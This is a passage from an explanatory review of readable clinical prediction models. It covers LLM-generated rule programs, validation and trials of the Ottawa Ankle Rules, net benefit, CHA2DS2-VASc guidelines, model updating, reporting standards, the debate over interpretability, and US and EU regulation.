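A language model can also write rules that a hospital would run on a computer rather than apply by hand. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a method in which the model writes a complete prediction program in Python. The program either follows a branching series of conditions or adds up weights for the conditions that apply. The weights may be decimals, and the definition sets no limit on the number of conditions. The aim is a program that people can inspect, test and revise.

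The language model starts with a table of statistics for each variable, such as its average and its relationship with the outcome. It writes a second table that lists each variable's expected effect, a medical reason and a suggested cut-off. It uses both tables to write a first program, which makes predictions for the training patients. The model then receives a sample of the patients the program misclassified, along with some that the previous version classified correctly but the new one gets wrong. It makes a small revision, and the cycle repeats. The system saves every valid version and finally selects the one that did best on separate validation data, so a new version doesn't have to be better than the old one.

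This feedback is more detailed than AgentScore's, but less private. AgentScore gives the language model only summary figures, whereas Medical Heuristic Learning puts individual training cases into its prompts. A hospital using an outside company's model would need permission to send it those records. AgentScore doesn't formally guarantee privacy either. When its developers simulated attacks to determine whether a particular person was in the data, the attacks did barely better than chance, but the developers warn that stronger ones might succeed.

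Xu, Yang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods, with the clearest advantages for small data sets and rare outcomes. When they simulated a change in the available variables, the language model revised the old program instead of starting again. An auditor can compare the saved versions to see exactly which conditions changed, which is useful when a hospital has to maintain a model for years.

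Lotfian Delouee and colleagues get their rules from a neural network instead of a language model. The network turns each patient's record into a short series of numbers, and a small decision tree finds rules in those numbers. No doctor could interpret such rules, so the method then looks for the original measurements that influence the numbers most and fits a new rule to them. Their rule for diabetes combines blood glucose and body mass index.

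The translated rules had a higher average AUC than rules learned directly from the measurements on five of six data sets. On a large diabetes survey, the translated rules averaged 0.76 and the directly learned rules 0.53. These figures describe single rules, not whole models, and the researchers partly used the test patients to decide which measurements to include, so the test was not fully independent. The translation can also lose most of what the network found. For heart disease, rules written in the network's own numbers had an average AUC of 0.98, but the versions that a doctor could read averaged only 0.72.

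## What else a model needs before it is used in care

Hospital staff may be able to read a score and add it up, yet not know whether it works for their patients, what to do at each total, or whether acting on it helps anyone. Dozens of validation studies and several trials have tested the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which doctors use to decide when to X-ray an injured ankle. CHA2DS2-VASc, the successor to CHADS2, came into wide use through guidelines, without a trial of whether using it helps patients.

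### Testing a rule on new patients

Ankle injuries account for up to 5% of emergency visits, but fewer than 15% of the X-rays show a fracture, according to *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*. The Ottawa rules recommend an ankle X-ray only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The patient could not walk four steps right after the injury and still can't in the emergency department.
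- The bone is tender over the bump on either side of the ankle, or along the last six centimetres of the back edge of either lower leg bone.

This is a unit-weighted checklist with a threshold of one. A doctor can finish it during the examination, with no laboratory result or calculation.

Missing a fracture is worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray, so sensitivity matters most. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, applied the rules to 200 patients. The rules flagged all 37 fractures and cleared about 40% of the patients without one. But with only 37 fractures, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 90%.

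Repeated studies narrow that uncertainty. In 2003, Bachmann and colleagues reviewed 32 such studies in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*. One was from a regional hospital in Spain, where the rules flagged 46 of 48 fractures. A Brazilian pilot study, *Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room*, cites the review as concluding that the rules accurately exclude fractures and can reduce unnecessary X-rays by 30% to 40%.

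The Bayesian stroke list had a weaker first test, because Letham and colleagues took the training and test patients from the same claims database. An external validation would apply the list's seven lines unchanged to people with atrial fibrillation elsewhere, and compare the share of patients on each line who had a stroke with the risk printed there. Researchers have already tested 2HELPS2B and AgentScore's cystic fibrosis checklist on outside patients.

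### Correcting the risks for a new setting

A model that still ranks patients well in a new hospital may need new risk figures, because the outcome may be more or less common there. With a risk score, the hospital can often keep the points and change only the table of risks.

Suppose a score predicts an average risk of 10%, but only 5% of local patients have the outcome. The odds of 5% are 0.47 times the odds of 10%, so a simple correction multiplies everyone's odds by 0.47. A printed risk of 30% would then become about 17%. This assumes the score overstates everyone's odds by the same factor, which the hospital can check by comparing predicted and observed risks at each total score.

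A rule list needs more patients than the score does if the hospital wants to re-estimate each line separately. The width of its interval suggests that line 1 of the stroke list captured about 370 of roughly 10,000 training patients. A hospital with 500 similar patients would expect about 18 on that line. If 11 of them had a stroke, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 83%, which is too wide to justify replacing the printed 58.9%. The hospital could instead multiply the odds on every line by one common factor, as with the score.

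### Net benefit

Even accurate risks don't tell a doctor when to act. That depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with treating or testing someone unnecessarily. Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients

Here w is t/(1 − t), where t is the lowest risk at which the doctor would act. A doctor who would X-ray an ankle with a 2% risk of fracture accepts 49 unnecessary X-rays for each fracture found, so w is 1/49.

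For example, X-raying all 463 patients at the Spanish hospital would have found all 48 fractures, with 415 unnecessary X-rays. Following the rules would have found 46 of the fractures, with 250 unnecessary X-rays.

| | X-ray everyone | Follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 48 | 46 |
| Unnecessary X-rays | 415 | 250 |
| Net benefit per 100 patients, threshold 2% | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Net benefit per 100 patients, threshold 1% | 9.5 | 9.4 |

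At a threshold of 2%, following the rules is better than X-raying everyone, by the equivalent of 0.3 more fractures found per 100 patients. At 1%, X-raying everyone is slightly better. The rules avoid 165 X-rays but miss two fractures, so they are worth following if missing one fracture is less bad than taking about 82 unnecessary X-rays.

AUC can't show whether a model is useful for a clinical decision, because it doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. Net benefit does, and it also allows the model to be compared with acting on everyone and acting on no one. A model that doesn't have a higher net benefit than both at a sensible threshold is useless for that decision, even if it ranks patients fairly well.

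### Trials of the ankle rules

The net benefit in the table was calculated on the assumption that doctors follow the rules. To find out whether they do, researchers have to introduce the rules in clinical practice and measure what happens.

*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compared a Canadian university hospital that introduced the rules with a community hospital that did not. The study covered all 2,342 adults with ankle injuries during five-month periods before and after the change. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the first hospital and rose by 2% at the second. The researchers did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result.

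*Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995) reported on 12,777 adults at eight teaching and community hospitals, in towns and cities of 10,000 to 3 million people. Ankle X-rays fell significantly at all eight. The trial compared each hospital with its own past, so a general trend towards fewer X-rays could explain part of the fall. The slight rise in X-rays at the comparison hospital in the 1994 study makes that less likely.

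The study with the strongest design was a trial that randomized five teaching hospitals in Paris, with 4,129 patients. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging*, a systematic review, reports that some of the hospitals taught their doctors the rules through meetings and printed materials. At those hospitals, the share of patients sent for X-rays fell from 98% to 78.9%, while at the others it went from 98.5% to 99%. Randomizing only five hospitals can't balance the groups well, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from chance alone. After the teaching period, the share at the hospitals that taught the rules rose to 83.1%, so part of the improvement had faded.

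Clinicians may need reminders to use even a simple, well-validated rule. The same review reports a study at a Boston urgent care centre, where staff used the ankle rules for 62% of patients without a pop-up reminder in the electronic record and for 93% with one. The effect on decisions may be smaller, because the study counted the rules as used when the record listed the relevant findings, and a reminder may improve note-taking more than it changes who gets an X-ray. The review classes the study as a randomized trial, but the review's table describes the patients as seen before and after the intervention.

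Fewer X-rays help only if doctors don't miss many more fractures. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, the developers' own summary, reports that the rules reduced X-rays, waiting times and costs without missed fractures or dissatisfied patients. The two missed fractures in Spain show that the rules can still miss fractures, even though particular studies reported none missed.

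The ankle rules had an advantage over many scores because their result is an instruction to order an X-ray or not. But even a clear instruction doesn't guarantee a prompt response, as the late observations in Oxford showed. A trial of a score therefore tests the staff, the equipment and the response as well as the score's arithmetic.

### How CHA2DS2-VASc became standard

European guidelines adopted CHA2DS2-VASc in 2010, the year its developers proposed it. In that first study, of 1,084 European patients, its AUC was only 0.606, and in the Medicaid data it did worse than the older CHADS2. So its success can't have come from ranking patients unusually well.

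The score's weak ranking matters less because the threshold for treatment is low. Anticoagulants prevent many strokes, and most people with atrial fibrillation have enough risk to justify taking them. The score is mainly used to identify the few who can safely go without. Anyone aged 75 or over gets two points for age alone, which is enough for a recommendation to treat, so the other items don't affect the recommendation for these patients.

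The 2024 European guidelines use CHA2DS2-VA, a version without the item for sex. They recommend anticoagulation at 2 points or more and say doctors should consider it at 1. They explain that female sex modifies stroke risk depending on age, rather than being a risk factor in its own right. They add that the item complicated decisions for doctors and patients, and left out people who are non-binary or transgender.

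For most patients the change makes no difference. The previous European guidelines gave women an extra point but set the thresholds for women one point higher, at 3 for a recommendation and 2 for consideration. A woman of 70 with hypertension used to have 3 points and a threshold of 3, and now has 2 points and a threshold of 2. The American guidelines keep the extra point and the higher threshold, so she gets the same recommendation under them.

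The evidence for the treatment is also stronger than the evidence for the cut-off. The European guidelines give anticoagulation for patients at raised risk their highest grade of evidence, A, which is based on multiple randomized trials. They give the use of 2 points to define raised risk their lowest grade, C, which is based here on expert agreement.

### Keeping a model up to date

Changing a score can cause errors even when the new version is better. Suppose a hospital's software switches to CHA2DS2-VA, but a poster on the ward still lists a threshold of 3 for women. The woman of 70 with hypertension now has 2 points, and a doctor who reads the poster would consider treatment rather than recommend it. Somebody has to be responsible for changing the score, the threshold and every copy of both at the same time.

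Many hospitals never update their models. Saelmans and colleagues found that only 13% of the 56 models in their review had been updated since their introduction. A readable model is easier to update because staff can see which item has become obsolete. But they can discover that the risks have drifted only by continuing to compare predictions with outcomes.

A successful model can also distort the data needed to update it. Line 1 of the hospital readmission list, for patients with bed sores and missed appointments, has a risk of 33%. If a support programme for them halved their readmissions, new data would show a risk of about 17%, below the 20% on line 4. An algorithm that learned a new list from these data would move these patients down the list, and the hospital might then withdraw the support that had lowered their risk. To avoid this, the developer needs to know who received the programme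 and estimate what their risk would have been without it.

Xu and colleagues designed Medical Heuristic Learning partly to revise existing rules when diagnostic criteria or hospital measurements change. But the revised rules are a new model, so the old validation results may not apply to them.

### How reviewers judge a prediction model

Most published models never reach the point of needing an update. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers published 381 prognostic models for Covid in the first 15 months of the pandemic. It cites two decades of reviews that found most published prediction models, whether based on regression or machine learning, to be of poor quality. Arshi and colleagues found that most articles on new models lack external validation, which is part of the same problem.

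PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. None of the questions is about whether a person can read the model or calculate it by hand, but several would reveal problems in the readable models described earlier.

One question is whether the predictors are available when doctors intend to use the model. This is a concern in the AgentScore experiments, where some models could use results from days after admission. Another question is whether developers who artificially balanced a rare outcome then recalibrated the model. If 10% of patients have an outcome and the developer repeats their records until the figure is 50%, then without recalibration a group with a true risk of 10% will appear to have a risk of 50%. The tool also covers whether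 the evaluation used data without such balancing and measured performance appropriately, for example through calibration, discrimination (which AUC measures) and net benefit.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a related guideline on what researchers should report when they develop or test prediction models. It is meant to make their reports complete, accurate and transparent. Transparency here mainly concerns the study, so a paper on a neural network can meet the standard while a paper on a five-item checklist can fail it.

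Neither document replaces a trial. A model could satisfy every question in PROBAST+AI without anyone knowing whether doctors would use it or whether patients would benefit.

### Proven reliability or a readable model

If trials and validation decide whether a model works, doctors may have less reason to insist on being able to read it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they should not. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilizes mood. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. He writes that without good evidence of some compensating benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice," because choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

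Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on its output, so an opaque model's extra accuracy is wasted if doctors distrust and ignore it. Suppose an opaque model would prevent 100 strokes if doctors always followed it, and a readable one would prevent 90. If doctors follow the opaque model 60% of the time and the readable one 80% of the time, the opaque model prevents 60 strokes and the readable one 72. On this argument, developers have a reason to build readable models even if doctors prefer them only out of prejudice.

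Hatherley and colleagues also think the preference may be justified. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it would improve results. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. The model's purpose matters too. In one study they cite, some pathologists cared less about a program's accuracy because they wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves.

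The comparison with drugs doesn't fully answer these points. It shows that doctors can reasonably use something they don't understand, but it doesn't show that understanding has no value when a readable alternative exists. But Hatherley and colleagues' argument depends on doctors following readable models more often or more wisely, and laypeople in the apartment experiments showed no such improvement. The AgentScore survey also suggests that proof of reliability can make doctors willing to use a model.

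The two positions are closer than they first appear, since London objects to preferring simple models without evidence of a benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque ones. A trial that compares patients' outcomes under each model, and leaves doctors free to follow or ignore the advice, would measure both the models' accuracy and doctors' willingness to use them. Without such a trial, the readable model is the better choice if the two are about equally accurate, because staff can find and correct its visible faults. If the opaque model is much more accurate, staff's ability to correct the readable one has to be weighed against the strokes or deaths the opaque one might prevent.

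### Readable models under American law

American law gives some weight to whether doctors can check a program's reasoning. Since 2016, it has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as one by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains the four criteria that a program must meet:

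1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

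A readable model has a clear advantage on the fourth criterion, since the program can show every rule and the patient's answer to each. But the FDA also recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, explain how to obtain each input, describe the data behind the model and summarize validation results. The program should point out missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. Software that displayed only the seven lines of the stroke list would fall well short, because a doctor couldn't tell which diagnosis codes count or whether the training patients resembled their own.

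An opaque model isn't automatically excluded either. The guidance calls for a plain-language account of the method and data, even when the program is complex or proprietary. In one example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't disclose its inputs or the variables that most influenced the result. That program fails the fourth criterion because the developer left out this information, and the example doesn't specify what type of model it uses.

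Even a readable model can be regulated as a medical device if it informs urgent decisions. The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that people under time pressure rely too much on automated advice. For example, it treats a program that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a drug as a device, however simple the score. The FDA may not enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it keeps oversight of the same program if it predicts events in the next 24 hours.

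This is awkward for checklists, because their developers designed them for clinicians who have to decide quickly. A doctor could review a four-item checklist in seconds, but software that uses it for an emergency would still fail the criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define "time-critical". Software for 2HELPS2B might be borderline. If a neurologist enters the EEG findings, it doesn't analyse the signal itself, but it predicts seizures within 24 hours. A printed card with the same points is not software, so the guidance doesn't cover it.

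### Readable models under European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, up to class III for death or irreversible damage. A calculator for a five-item score and a neural network can therefore fall into the same class if they inform the same decision.

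The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need independent assessment. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. A short rule list makes that easier, but the Act also requires risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and a model can be readable without meeting any of these requirements. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

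Under the Act, how a model was made may matter more than its length. The preamble says that the definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. That probably excludes a CHADS2 calculator, because the score's developers chose its points by judgement. A score that looks just as simple may count as AI if a program learned it from data.

Hospitals that build their own models are exempt from most of the European device regulation's requirements if, among other conditions, they don't transfer the software to another organisation and no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has asked the US Congress to create a separate system for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of regulating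 it like a commercial device or leaving it unregulated.
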